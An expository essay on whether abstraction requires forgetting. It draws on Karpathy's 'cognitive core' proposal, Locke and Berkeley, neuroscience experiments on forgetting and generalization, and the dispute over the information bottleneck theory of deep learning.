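# Whether abstraction requires discarding detail, and what that means for AI models that memorize

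## What it means to abstract, to remember and to forget

Abstraction means treating different cases as the same in some respect, so that a learner can apply what it finds out about one to the others. A child who burns a hand on one stove and keeps away from the next has abstracted. Neuroscientists and learning theorists have argued that this ability depends on forgetting, because a mind that kept every detail of every stove would have trouble seeing what stoves have in common. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, complicate this view. They can recite long passages from their training text, yet they also generalize, meaning that they perform well on cases that were not in the text. The question matters for AI safety as well as psychology, because developers teach models values partly by example, and the examples cannot cover every situation.

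AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a recent version of this view in October 2025, in the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had brought up small children, who learn languages easily but keep almost no memories of their first years. Karpathy said that people are better than language models at seeing general patterns because their memories are poor: "We're not actually that good at memorization, which is actually a feature." People who can't retain the details have to look for the pattern. A language model doesn't have to, since it can sometimes reproduce a whole random string of characters after one or two passes over it, which no person could do. Karpathy thought all this remembered text was "probably very distracting" to the models.

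Karpathy's remedy is a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the procedures for solving problems but lacks most of the stored knowledge. He guessed that a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, might be enough for a very good one, when he estimated that the leading models had about a trillion. When asked a factual question, such a model would detect that it lacked the answer and look it up. He would still keep some basic curriculum in the model, because a model that had to look up everything could hardly think at all.

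### Where a language model keeps things

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model ("parameters" means nearly the same thing). The *activations* are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so they differ for every input. Text goes in as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context window* is the stretch of text the model can take in at one time. It contains the user's question, any document that came with it, and whatever the model has written so far.

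Training usually begins with *pretraining*, in which the network predicts each next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the internet. When it errs, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Karpathy holds that pretraining does two unrelated things at once, giving the network facts and developing the small internal circuits it uses to solve problems. *Fine-tuning* is further, much shorter training on chosen examples, such as conversations that show a helpful assistant. Karpathy was surprised by how fast a model takes on an assistant's manner this way while keeping what it learned in pretraining.

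A detail can therefore be stored in the weights or in the context window. Karpathy likens the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago and the context window to working memory. A model that saw a book only in training answers questions about it roughly correctly, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its context window. Patel compares how much storage the weights and the context window provide per token. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the weights total 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in the context window adds about 320 kilobytes of stored activations, about 35 million times as much.

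These figures measure capacity, not how much information is stored. One token from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand can be written in about 17 bits, far less than 320 kilobytes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, also doubted that the compression into the weights is as dramatic as it sounds, because most tokens carry little or no new information. The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, describes the weights as a dense encoding of the entire training corpus, but at a fourteenth of a bit per token they cannot hold most of that corpus word for word, so it is imprecise to say that a model "remembers everything". Researchers have measured how many bits a model does hold about its training data.

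### Three claims in one

The claim that abstraction requires forgetting can mean three things. The first is that a system's answer must leave out detail. The second is that its internal representation, the activations from which it computes the answer, must also leave out detail. The third is that the system must forget the examples it learned from, so that its weights hold only the general pattern. People often confuse these claims and so treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

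Suppose a system has to sort the eight three-bit inputs, 000 to 111, by their first bit. It puts 000, 001, 010 and 011 in pile 0 and the other four in pile 1. Someone who sees only which pile the system chose can't tell which of four inputs it was given, because the answer leaves out the other two bits. An answer that kept those bits would put every input in its own pile and sort nothing, so it is true by definition that the answer discards detail.

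A system does not have to discard detail from its internal representation in order to abstract. Suppose one system copies the first bit of a three-bit input into an internal store, throws the other two away and answers from the store. Another system copies all three bits but reads only the first. The two systems give the same answer on each of the eight possible inputs. Both treat 000 and 011 alike, so both abstract. But only the first system *discards* anything, because nobody could tell from its store whether the input ended in 00 or 11. The second system *ignores* the last two bits, which remain in its store but have no effect on its answer.

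The difference between the two systems matters if the task changes to sorting by the second bit. The system that kept everything needs only a new instruction about which bit to read, while the system that discarded the second bit can't do the task. Keeping everything takes three times the storage, and a stored bit that isn't needed can influence the answer if something goes wrong with the reading. Discarding may also help a system that learns. A person told these two systems which bit mattered, but a learning system has to find that out, and it may do so sooner if it has less to choose from. This three-bit example can't show whether discarding helps in that way.

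The claim about forgetting examples is about learning. Suppose a learner sees six of the inputs with their correct piles, with 001 and 111 held back as a test. A list of the six doesn't show where either of the other two belongs. A learner that has arrived at the rule "go by the first bit" sorts both correctly, whether or not it also keeps the list. Keeping the list is *memorization*, the storing of information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern would predict. Memorization is separate from how much of the current input a system keeps. The system with the one-bit store could have all six training examples written into its weights, and the system with the three-bit store could have none.

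The list is harmless until the data contain a mistake. Suppose someone mislabels 011 as pile 1. The first-bit rule now fits only five of the six examples. A different rule, "pile 1 if the first bit or the third bit is 1", fits all six but sends the test input 001 to the wrong pile. This is *overfitting*, in which a learner fits the accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases as a result. The standard defence is *regularization*, which is any pressure in training towards simpler solutions. A common form, weight decay, shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. With enough regularization, the learner ends up with the first-bit rule, which gets the mislabelled example wrong.

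The learner could also keep the first-bit rule and record 011 as an exception. It would then have memorized a wrong answer, but it would fit all six examples, still get 001 and 111 right, and be wrong only on 011. A learner can therefore memorize an example without changing its rule, so the risk of overfitting does not by itself show that a learner should forget examples.

### Locke and Berkeley

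Philosophers have long distinguished discarding detail from ignoring it. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, held that a child's first ideas are of particular people, such as the nurse and the mother. Later the child notices that many others resemble them and forms the general idea of man. The child does this only by leaving out of its ideas of Peter and James, Mary and Jane whatever is peculiar to each, so as to "retain only what is common to them all". Leaving out the human shape and some other properties as well gives the idea of animal. For Locke, a general idea is the part of a particular idea that remains when the rest is removed.

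Abstraction of this kind discards detail without forgetting it. The ideas of Peter and Paul stay in the mind next to the idea of man, and Locke invites his reader to compare them. Limited memory was only one of his reasons for valuing general terms. He thought that no mind could keep a distinct idea of every bird and tree it had met, but also that a separate name for each thing, even if someone could manage it, would do little for knowledge, which grows by "general views". He observed that people do name particulars when they matter, as jockeys name their horses.

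In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), George Berkeley replied that he had looked for such ideas in his own mind and found none. Any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized, and had a particular colour. Locke had written that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other kind, but "all and none of these at once", and Berkeley simply asked his readers whether they had an idea like that.

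Berkeley's own account was that a particular idea becomes general by standing for all the others of its sort. A geometer draws a black line an inch long and shows how to cut it in half, and the method holds for every line. The geometer might also use a drawing of a right-angled isosceles triangle to prove that the three angles add up to two right angles. The drawing shows the right angle and the equal sides, but the proof mentions neither, so, as Berkeley pointed out, it would still hold if they were different. He allowed that one may consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles. This corresponds to the system that stores three bits and reads one. Berkeley's remark about the proof also suggests how to test whether a system really ignores a detail. One can change the detail and see whether the result changes.

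Introspection is weak evidence about how minds work, and Berkeley and Locke may have been talking past each other. Patrick Connolly, in *Berkeley and Locke*, traces their disagreement to different notions of an idea. Berkeley tied ideas closely to perception, while Locke allowed them content that is not perceptual. A description of a triangle, unlike a picture of one, can leave the size of the angles unspecified. Walmsley (2014), in *Locke, Ayers, and Abstraction*, notes that scholars have also tried to defend Locke's theory against Berkeley's attack. But Berkeley's example matters here even if he did not refute Locke. A proof from a fully detailed diagram does reach a general conclusion, so discarding detail cannot be the only way to reach one.

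### What the cognitive core assumes

Karpathy makes two independent arguments. The first is that a weak memory forces people to find patterns as they learn. Because this argument is about learning, it gives no reason to think that deleting knowledge from a finished model would improve the patterns already in it. The second is that stored text distracts language models when they are used, which means they fail to ignore what they should. If they ignored it perfectly, deleting it would make them smaller and cheaper to run but would not improve their thinking.

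Karpathy ran into this failure while writing nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, he says the AI coding agents he tried "kept misunderstanding the code because they have too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things. He had written his own routine for keeping several processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Mowshowitz had noticed the same habit but explained it differently. He thought the agents reasonably assumed the standard routine, since hardly anyone writes their own, but were wrong to hold to that assumption after being told otherwise. On his reading, the fix is a model that gives more weight to its context window, however much it has memorized.

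The complaint also soon became outdated. By February 2026, according to Willison, Karpathy was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited their higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, not weaker memory.

Small models have improved, which gives Karpathy's view some support. Goedecke points out that the original GPT-3, with probably 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a test of language, mathematics and general knowledge, and that a later model 58 times smaller scores about 65%. But the test also rewards knowing facts, so the improvement is better evidence that early models used their parameters inefficiently than that knowledge hinders a model.

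The more serious doubt is whether anyone can separate thinking from knowledge. Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis will prove wrong. He thinks a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but far less knowledge would be rather dumb in practice. He does grant that people with exceptional memories can struggle to benefit from them, because they do not select what is worth keeping.

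Goedecke gives a possible reason for the doubt. People learn a reasoning technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after much practice. The technique may continue to depend on those examples, so removing them may remove it too. He also cites Anthropic's interpretability research, which examines the activity inside models, as finding that larger models have better abstractions. A question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also has recognizable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If this holds generally, the capacity that lets a model store more detail also lets it form broader concepts, and a core of a billion parameters could be short of both. An experiment can directly test whether reasoning depends on stored knowledge by removing that knowledge from a model and checking how well it reasons afterwards.

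## How forgetting may help brains generalize

Neuroscientists can speed up or slow down forgetting in laboratory animals and observe how their behavior changes. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, Richards and Frankland (2017) combined results from such experiments with ideas from machine learning. They argued that the purpose of memory is to guide decisions, and that a brain that kept a faithful record of everything would make worse decisions. In their view, the brain has mechanisms that actively cause forgetting.

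Richards and Frankland doubt that the purpose of forgetting is to make room for new memories. A human brain has 80 to 90 billion neurons, and they estimate from simple network models that a tenth of these could hold about a billion separate memories. If space isn't the constraint, forgetting may have some other use.

### Forgetting as an active process

Learning strengthens some synapses, the connections between neurons, and weakens others, so that the pattern of activity from an event becomes more likely to recur. Forgetting can reverse these changes. A cell can weaken a synapse by withdrawing receptor molecules from its surface. In one experiment that Richards and Frankland describe, rats that received a weak shock on entering a dark compartment avoided the compartment an hour later but not a day later. Rats given a substance that blocks this withdrawal still avoided it the next day. A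 cell can also dismantle a synapse. Mice normally recognize a familiar object one day after seeing it but not three days after. When researchers inhibited Rac1, a protein that helps dismantle synapses, mice still recognized the object after five days.

The growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that memories of particular events depend on at first, also causes forgetting. The new neurons compete with established ones for connections and so disturb the circuits that hold older memories. Mice that received a shock and then had a running wheel in their cage for six weeks grew new neurons at about twice the usual rate and had a weaker memory of where the shock happened. When researchers suppressed the growth of new neurons, mice forgot more slowly.

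Richards and Frankland claim that forgetting has two benefits, one of which is flexibility when the world changes. In one experiment, mice learned where to find a platform in a pool, and researchers then moved it to the opposite side. Mice that had grown extra neurons in the meantime had forgotten more of the old location and found the new one sooner, while mice with suppressed neuron growth were slower. In a test with odours, extra forgetting helped mice learn pairings that contradicted the old ones, but not entirely new pairings. This suggested that forgetting reduced interference from old memories without improving learning in general.

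This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns outdated information, and a mouse that searches for the platform in its old place has not failed to abstract. Forgetting is also only one way to cope with change. Richards and Frankland mention that a brain can tie a memory to the context where it was true, and that some artificial networks with a separate memory store can learn new things without losing old ones. In simulations they cite, the best rate of forgetting depended on how often the environment changed.

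They also claim that forgetting reduces overfitting, which bears directly on abstraction. In their example, someone who remembered the exact pattern on every football they had seen would struggle to predict the next one, while someone who remembered only that footballs are made of interlocking pentagons and hexagons would do well. They compare the brain's ways of forgetting with forms of regularization. Weight decay resembles the weakening of synapses, deleting weights the loss of synapses, and adding random noise to weights the disturbance from new neurons.

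The parallels are plausible, but Richards and Frankland reason from machines to brains. They take from machine learning the principle that limiting the information in a network's weights improves its predictions, then point out that the brain has mechanisms that might do the same. The University of Toronto's announcement, *Why forgetting is really important for memory*, also presents regularization as a concept from AI models. Because the argument starts from machine learning, the paper is not independent support for the view that artificial networks need to forget.

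They do offer one direct biological test. Rats shocked in one box at first fear only that box, but after a longer delay they also freeze in a different one. Blocking the withdrawal of receptors, which slows forgetting, also stopped the fear from spreading. Richards and Frankland regard the spread as useful because the animal can now recognize danger outside the exact circumstances of the first shock. But the second box was never dangerous. The rat may have drawn a sensible general lesson or simply lost the ability to tell the boxes apart, and it would freeze in either case.

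### The notebook and the student

An older theory, *complementary learning systems*, gives forgetting a smaller role. It holds that the brain has a fast system that stores individual experiences, mainly in the hippocampus, and a slow one that gradually learns regularities, mainly in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The hippocampus trains the neocortex by replaying memories. Neuroscientists call the resulting reorganization *systems consolidation*. In the standard version of the theory, memories eventually transfer completely to the neocortex. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, built a mathematical model to test whether complete transfer is a good idea.

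The model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment. It takes an input x, which is a list of 100 numbers, and produces an answer

y = v · x + ε

where v is a fixed list of weights and ε is random noise. The less noise there is relative to the signal v · x, the more predictable the environment. A "student" stands for the neocortex. It has 100 adjustable weights w of its own and predicts w · x, so it would predict as well as anything could if it found the teacher's weights. A "notebook" stands for the hippocampus. It is a network that stores each example after a single exposure and can later restore the whole from a fragment.

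Learning starts when the notebook stores 100 examples from the teacher. It then repeatedly reactivates them at random. Each time, the student compares its prediction with the stored answer and shifts its weights slightly to reduce the squared error, (y − w · x)². The average error over the 100 stored examples measures how well the student has memorized, while the average over all the examples the teacher might produce in future measures how well it generalizes.

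When the teacher is noiseless, both errors keep falling as replay continues, and the student ends up generalizing well and remembering everything. When the teacher is noisy, each stored answer includes the noise from that one occasion, and the notebook replays it unchanged. A student with as many weights as examples can eventually fit every answer exactly, including the noise. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, the student's memory of the examples kept improving, but its predictions of new cases improved at first and then got worse. When the noise was twenty times as strong as the signal, any replay could do harm.

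Sun and colleagues therefore propose that transfer stops when more of it would make predictions worse. To find that point, the brain could keep a few memories out of the replay and stop when the student's errors on them begin to rise. It could also judge by how fast the student learns at first, since predictable material is quicker to learn. On this theory, an animal would transfer the general fact that ravines tend to have water, while its memory of the safe route to one particular spring could stay in the hippocampus permanently.

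Nothing is forgotten in this model. The student that stops early never learns the noise, and the notebook can still recall every example. Sun and colleagues give a reason to keep accidental detail out of the part of a system that makes predictions, but no reason to erase it from the whole system. The student depends on the stored detail, because replay lets it learn from the same experience many times. On its own, the notebook predicted new cases poorly, since a new list of 100 numbers is rarely similar to a stored one. The student is a very simple network, with exactly as many weights as examples, so these results may not apply to networks with billions of weights.

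The two systems could be in the same part of the brain. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews a model in which one pathway through the hippocampus keeps episodes distinct, while another learns more gradually and extracts what they have in common.

### What people lose over four days

A popular account holds that forgetting produces abstraction because details fade first and leave the gist behind. If so, memories should become vaguer with time. But a person can also lose access to a whole memory, which would be as sharp as ever if it came back. Someone who met a friend by a fountain in the north-east corner of a park might later remember only that they met in the park, or might not recall the meeting at all. In *Dissociating memory accessibility and precision in forgetting*, Berens, Richards and Horner (2020) ran a preregistered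 experiment to separate these possibilities, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Richards had argued for the benefits of forgetting three years earlier.

The 431 participants learned online to associate each of 200 words with a position on a circle. Half the words named natural things and half named manmade ones. The positions for one category were random, while those for the other clustered around one part of the circle, which gave participants a general pattern to learn. Separate groups took a test immediately or after 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 or 96 hours. They saw each word again and moved a cursor to the position they remembered.

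Berens and colleagues treated each person's answers as a mixture of random guesses, spread evenly around the circle, and genuine memories, bunched around the correct position. The share of genuine memories, p, measures accessibility, and the tightness of the bunching measures precision. To compare the two they converted both into units of information. A guess has the greatest possible uncertainty, log(2π), and a remembered answer has a smaller uncertainty, H. The total information a person retains is then

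p × (log(2π) − H)

so it can fall because fewer memories come back or because those that do are less exact.

For the words with random positions, accessibility fell much faster than precision over the four days. A follow-up analysis found no loss of precision, and the data were about 16 times as likely if precision had stayed constant as if it had declined. The participants forgot whole associations, and the ones they remembered were about as precise as on the first day.

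Learning a common pattern, by contrast, let participants recall positions for more of the clustered words, but less exactly. These effects cancelled out, so total information did not differ overall between the two categories. Berens and colleagues had expected the trade-off to develop over time, as details faded and participants relied more on the pattern. The evidence was about five to one against this, short of the ten to one they had set as their threshold. In an exploratory analysis, answers for the clustered words drifted away from the common pattern as the days passed.

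These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that gist is what remains when detail decays. Detail didn't decay in the memories people could still retrieve, and the gist didn't become more prominent. Memories were less precise when there was a pattern to learn, perhaps because similar positions interfered with one another. But the experiment tested only words that participants had studied, so it didn't measure how well they would have placed new ones. Four days may also be too short for slower changes to appear, and the method can't distinguish lost memories from those people failed to retrieve.

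### People with exceptional memory

If abstraction requires forgetting, people who forget very little should be bad at it. Richards and Frankland begin their paper with such a person, the Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied for many years. Luria reported that Shereshevsky could forget something only by willing himself to, and that he could not generalize across instances. Luria described giving him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, and so on, which Shereshevsky memorized digit by digit without noticing the rule.

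This is an anecdote about one man, with no comparison group. Shereshevsky also had intense synaesthesia. Sounds and words set off vivid images and tastes, which might have distracted him from patterns regardless of how good his memory was. His failure to notice a rule also doesn't show that he was unable to grasp it.

The other familiar case is Ireneo Funes, a character in a 1942 story by Jorge Luis Borges who remembers everything after a riding accident. It bothers Funes that a dog seen from the side has the same name as the dog seen from the front a minute later. The narrator suspects that Funes can't really think, because thinking means forgetting differences. The story illustrates the claim well but isn't evidence for it. Someone could remember both views of the dog in full and still call it a dog, just as Berkeley's geometer sees a right angle in the diagram and leaves it out of the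 proof.

People with *highly superior autobiographical memory* can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave twenty of them lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that left out the theme word, "sleep". People with ordinary memory often misremember the missing word as having been on the list. The people with exceptional memory made this mistake about as often as the comparison group, so they had apparently picked up the theme too.

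That result is only indirect evidence against Funes. These people have exceptional memory for their own lives but much closer to normal memory for word lists, so the task may not have drawn on their unusual ability. False memories are also an uncertain measure of abstraction. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (2026), on the same word-list task, cites experiments in which false memories of context appeared only after people had been tested on generalization, and only where they had generalized successfully. In those experiments, making the inference seems to have distorted the memory, whereas the argument for forgetting requires the loss of detail to come before the inference.

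### Does forgetting cause generalization?

The most direct recent experiments come from Frankland's laboratory in Toronto. In *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, Ko, Rong and colleagues (2025) labelled the mouse neurons that had helped store an event, together called an *engram*. Over time these neurons changed their connections and became active in situations that only resembled the original one. When the researchers stopped new neurons from forming, the rewiring did not happen and the memories stayed precise. Promoting the growth of new neurons made generalized memories appear sooner.

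In *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025) isolated the hippocampus's part in this. They tagged the hippocampal neurons that were active while a mouse explored box A, then reactivated them with light while the mouse received a shock in box C. Two days later the mouse froze more in A than in B, a box not linked to the shock. After fourteen days it froze in both. When the researchers first used radiation to cut the growth of new neurons by about 80 percent, the mouse still froze only in A after fourteen days. When they tagged neurons in the cortex instead, mice froze in both boxes from the start, with or without radiation.

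Both experiments manipulated the growth of new neurons, so they show more than a correlation. They also complicate the model of Sun and colleagues, in which the fast store keeps its examples intact, because here the hippocampal memory itself became less specific. But they share the weakness of the earlier rat study. Golbabaei and colleagues define a low-resolution memory as equal freezing in the two boxes, and researchers also treat freezing in the second box as the sign of generalization. If the same measurement is used for both, forgetting and generalization will necessarily appear together. Researchers would have to score memory for old cases separately from accuracy on new cases, which must have right and wrong answers, to find out whether losing detail improves prediction.

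Most of the recent studies of people don't find that worse memory helps them generalize. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* (Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova, 2024), one group of students memorized which of eight scenes belonged to each of eight cartoon animals. Four scenes were forests and four were mountains, but nobody told the students that this mattered. Another group was taught directly, with feedback, which animals lived in forests and which in mountains. Both groups then sorted a mixture of the original animals and new ones into the two categories. The memorizers got 72 percent right and the other group 75 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was no reliable overall difference on the new animals alone. The memorizers also remembered the exact scene for 71 percent of the original animals. Training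 them to remember individual scenes had not stopped them from learning the categories, although Houser and colleagues did find partial evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of knowledge.

Young children learn a lot but remember few events, yet a recent study of them found no evidence that forgetting helps them generalize. *The dependence of children's generalization on episodic memory varies with age* (Karjack, Newcombe and Ngo, 2025) describes an experiment in which 121 children aged three to eight watched animals find homes in two towns. Mammals went to one town and birds to the other, and each species had its own place, so that all the horses, for example, lived at the castle. Children who remembered more exactly where the individual horses had gone were better at guessing where a new horse would go. For a species they had not seen, such as a deer, they had to use the broader rule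 about mammals, and the precision of their memories made no detectable difference. The youngest often generalized correctly from unreliable memories, so a child can evidently form a broad rule without keeping the particulars. Because the study was correlational, it can't rule out that losing them helps.

Results from adults over longer delays are similar. In *Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary* (2020), participants applied a learned pattern to new images less well after a week than after a day, and those with more precise memories of the old images applied it better. By contrast, *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* (2018) describes experiments in which the more people forgot of a sequence of movements, the more their practice helped them learn a sequence of words with the same structure. But a correlation like this may arise before any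 forgetting happens, because people who are attending to what experiences have in common may take in less of the rest. *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction* (2022) found that people remembered the order of items less well when the items followed a rule, and that this gap was present at the immediate test and did not grow significantly afterwards.

Some newer work suggests that generalization comes from reactivating memories. In *Memory reactivation during sleep promotes structure abstraction*, Solomon, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) taught people categories whose features varied together according to a hidden structure. When people learned two categories in immediate succession, a shared structure did not help them learn the second, and the researchers attribute abstraction to memory reactivation during sleep. In *Brief memory reactivations enable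 generalization of offline visual perceptual learning mechanisms* (2025), people who briefly reactivated their memory of a visual skill could then apply it at a new position in their field of view, while people who did not showed no significant improvement there. Both findings fit the student and notebook model, in which the slow learner improves because stored examples are reactivated.

It is also unclear how much of what animals forget is gone. A review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), describes mice that no longer showed a fear memory in ordinary tests but froze when researchers used light to stimulate the neurons that had stored it. According to *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* (2025), the same method recovers memories that mice formed in infancy and seemed to have lost. So the animals had not discarded these memories. But freezing shows only that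 a link to the shock survived, not that the animal could again tell one box from another.

Briefly returning an animal to the original box restores that ability, and researchers usually conclude that the details were still in the hippocampus. *Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning (BaconREM)* (2024) offers another explanation. In its computer model, the details are permanently lost, and the animal recovers the ability because it relearns them while it is back in the box.

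## Compression as an explanation of generalization

Richards and Frankland took from machine learning the principle that a network predicts better when it holds less information. Learning theorists have stated this principle mathematically for both a network's activations and its weights. For activations, they claim that a network generalizes because it compresses each input, keeping what predicts the answer and dropping the rest. For weights, they claim that it generalizes when its weights hold little information about particular training examples.

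### What the information bottleneck rewards

The *entropy* of a variable, written H, measures how uncertain its value is. If the eight three-bit inputs from 000 to 111 are equally likely, it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one a system received, so the entropy is 3 bits. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

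I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here X is the input, Z is the system's internal representation of it, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. If a system stores only the first bit, four inputs remain possible. That is 2 bits of uncertainty, so I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If it stores all three bits, no uncertainty remains and I(X;Z) is 3 bits. When the task is to sort inputs by their first bit, both representations determine the correct pile, Y, so I(Y;Z) is 1 bit in each case.

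In 1999 the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck*, the principle that a good representation keeps what predicts the target and drops the rest of the input. It looks for the Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The number β sets how much a bit about the answer counts relative to a bit stored about the input. A store's score is the number of bits it holds about the input minus β times the number it holds about the answer, and lower is better. With β = 2, the one-bit store scores 1 − 2 = −1, the three-bit store scores 3 − 2 = +1, and an empty store scores 0, so the bottleneck selects the one-bit store. Raising β does not help the three-bit store catch up, because it holds two more bits about the input and no more about the answer, so it always scores two higher. If β is below 1, the empty store has the lowest score,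 because storing even the useful bit adds more to the score than it subtracts.

Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, explains the bottleneck as a relaxed version of the minimal sufficient summary. Statisticians call a summary of the data *sufficient* if it keeps everything relevant to the target, and *minimal* if it is also the simplest such summary. In the sorting task, the first bit is the minimal sufficient summary. Most real data have no exact summary of this kind, so the bottleneck allows a representation to lose a little relevant information if this compresses the data much more.

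The preference for the smaller store follows from the definition, not from a discovery about learning. The formula penalizes every stored bit but has no term for mistakes on new cases. The system that stores three bits and reads only one is therefore penalized for all three, so discarding detail improves the score but ignoring it does not.

Intuitively, compression should also help with new cases, because putting many inputs into one group gives the learner more examples of each group. A learner that sees only the first bit needs one correct example from each pile to sort all eight inputs. But someone has to pick out the first bit beforehand. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) proves that simpler representations can greatly reduce the number of examples that guarantee a given accuracy when the compression is fixed before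 the learner sees any training data. It also proves that a low-entropy representation does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs when the learner works out the compression from the same training data, as deep networks do.

The mislabelled example from the sorting task shows why. The rule that fitted the mistake, "pile 1 if the first bit or the third bit is 1", sends two of the eight inputs to pile 0 and six to pile 1. Its answer therefore carries only about 0.81 bits of information about the input, compared with 1 bit for the correct rule, so the wrong rule compresses more.

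Even with a fixed compression, the guarantee can be of little practical use. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed that for some inputs with a great many rare values and an entropy of only 2 bits, a learner might need as many as 2¹⁰⁰ examples to reduce the error to 1 percent.

### The dispute over the compression phase

The information bottleneck became a theory of deep learning when Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured mutual information in a small network. The network had to give a yes-or-no answer to each of 4,096 artificial patterns of twelve binary inputs, and its layers narrowed from twelve neurons to two. Throughout training, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the correct answer.

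Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that a network's layers gained information about the answer in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They believed that this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They proposed that it came from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using one small random batch of examples at a time. Once the network makes few errors, the differences between batches outweigh the average direction of improvement, and the weights drift randomly. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift removes irrelevant detail from the layers.

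*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the two phases with the original code and then changed only the *activation function*, which each neuron applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. The original network used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The paper replaced it with ReLU, a function common in practice, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose in every ReLU layer without falling again.

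The way both groups measured information explains this. They divided each neuron's range into equal intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. As training enlarges the weights, a tanh neuron's weighted sums grow and its outputs move towards −1 and 1. More activations then fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops. In a minimal model with one such neuron, the measured information rose at first and then fell to about 1 bit, the information in a coin toss. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so growing weights spread its positive outputs over more bins.

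Saxe and colleagues also found that networks could generalize well or badly whether or not they compressed. The original tanh network compressed and generalized well, but a tanh network trained on 30 percent of the data compressed while it overfitted. Networks that did not compress generalized well in some settings and badly in others. The random wandering did not cause compression. When they computed each adjustment from all the training examples at once, which removes the randomness, tanh networks still compressed about as much.

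One experiment by Saxe and colleagues does support a weaker form of the theory. They trained a network with 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were irrelevant. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though its total information about the input did not fall. The fall happened while the network was learning to use the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. To get a finite measurement, they had to assume a fixed amount of noise in the activations, so the fall means that the irrelevant inputs came to have little effect compared with that noise. Someone reading the activations exactly might still have recovered those inputs.

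Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that choosing different bins would not remove this difficulty. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. With an activation function that always rises, such as tanh, two different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different activations, so anyone who could read the activations with perfect precision could work out the input. For the 4,096 patterns, the true mutual information is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. With continuous inputs it is infinite. In neither case can it fall, so the changes that earlier researchers had plotted must have come from the binning.

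Goldfeld and colleagues then made the quantity meaningful by adding a little random noise to every neuron, so that the network actually lost very fine differences. They built an estimator with a proven error limit and found that information about the input sometimes fell during training. It fell because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Bins detect the same clustering in an ordinary network, which explains the earlier plots.

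Clustering wasn't necessary for generalization either. One noisy tanh network compressed its input and reached 97 percent accuracy on new cases, but late in training its loss on those cases began to rise while two of its layers kept compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the same network with a form of regularization that prevents neurons from saturating. This version showed almost no compression, reached 98 percent accuracy, and its loss on new cases didn't rise. They concluded that compression and generalization "may not be causally related". They compared only two small networks, but one counterexample is enough to show that generalization doesn't always require compression.

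Goldfeld and colleagues also studied a larger network that reads handwritten digits. Even when they recorded only whether each neuron's output was positive or negative, nearly every one of 10,000 images had its own pattern of activations in every layer. But images of the same digit moved closer together in the later layers, so a network can treat inputs alike while keeping enough detail to tell them apart. Alomrani adds that invertible networks, whose layers are designed to lose no information, also perform well.

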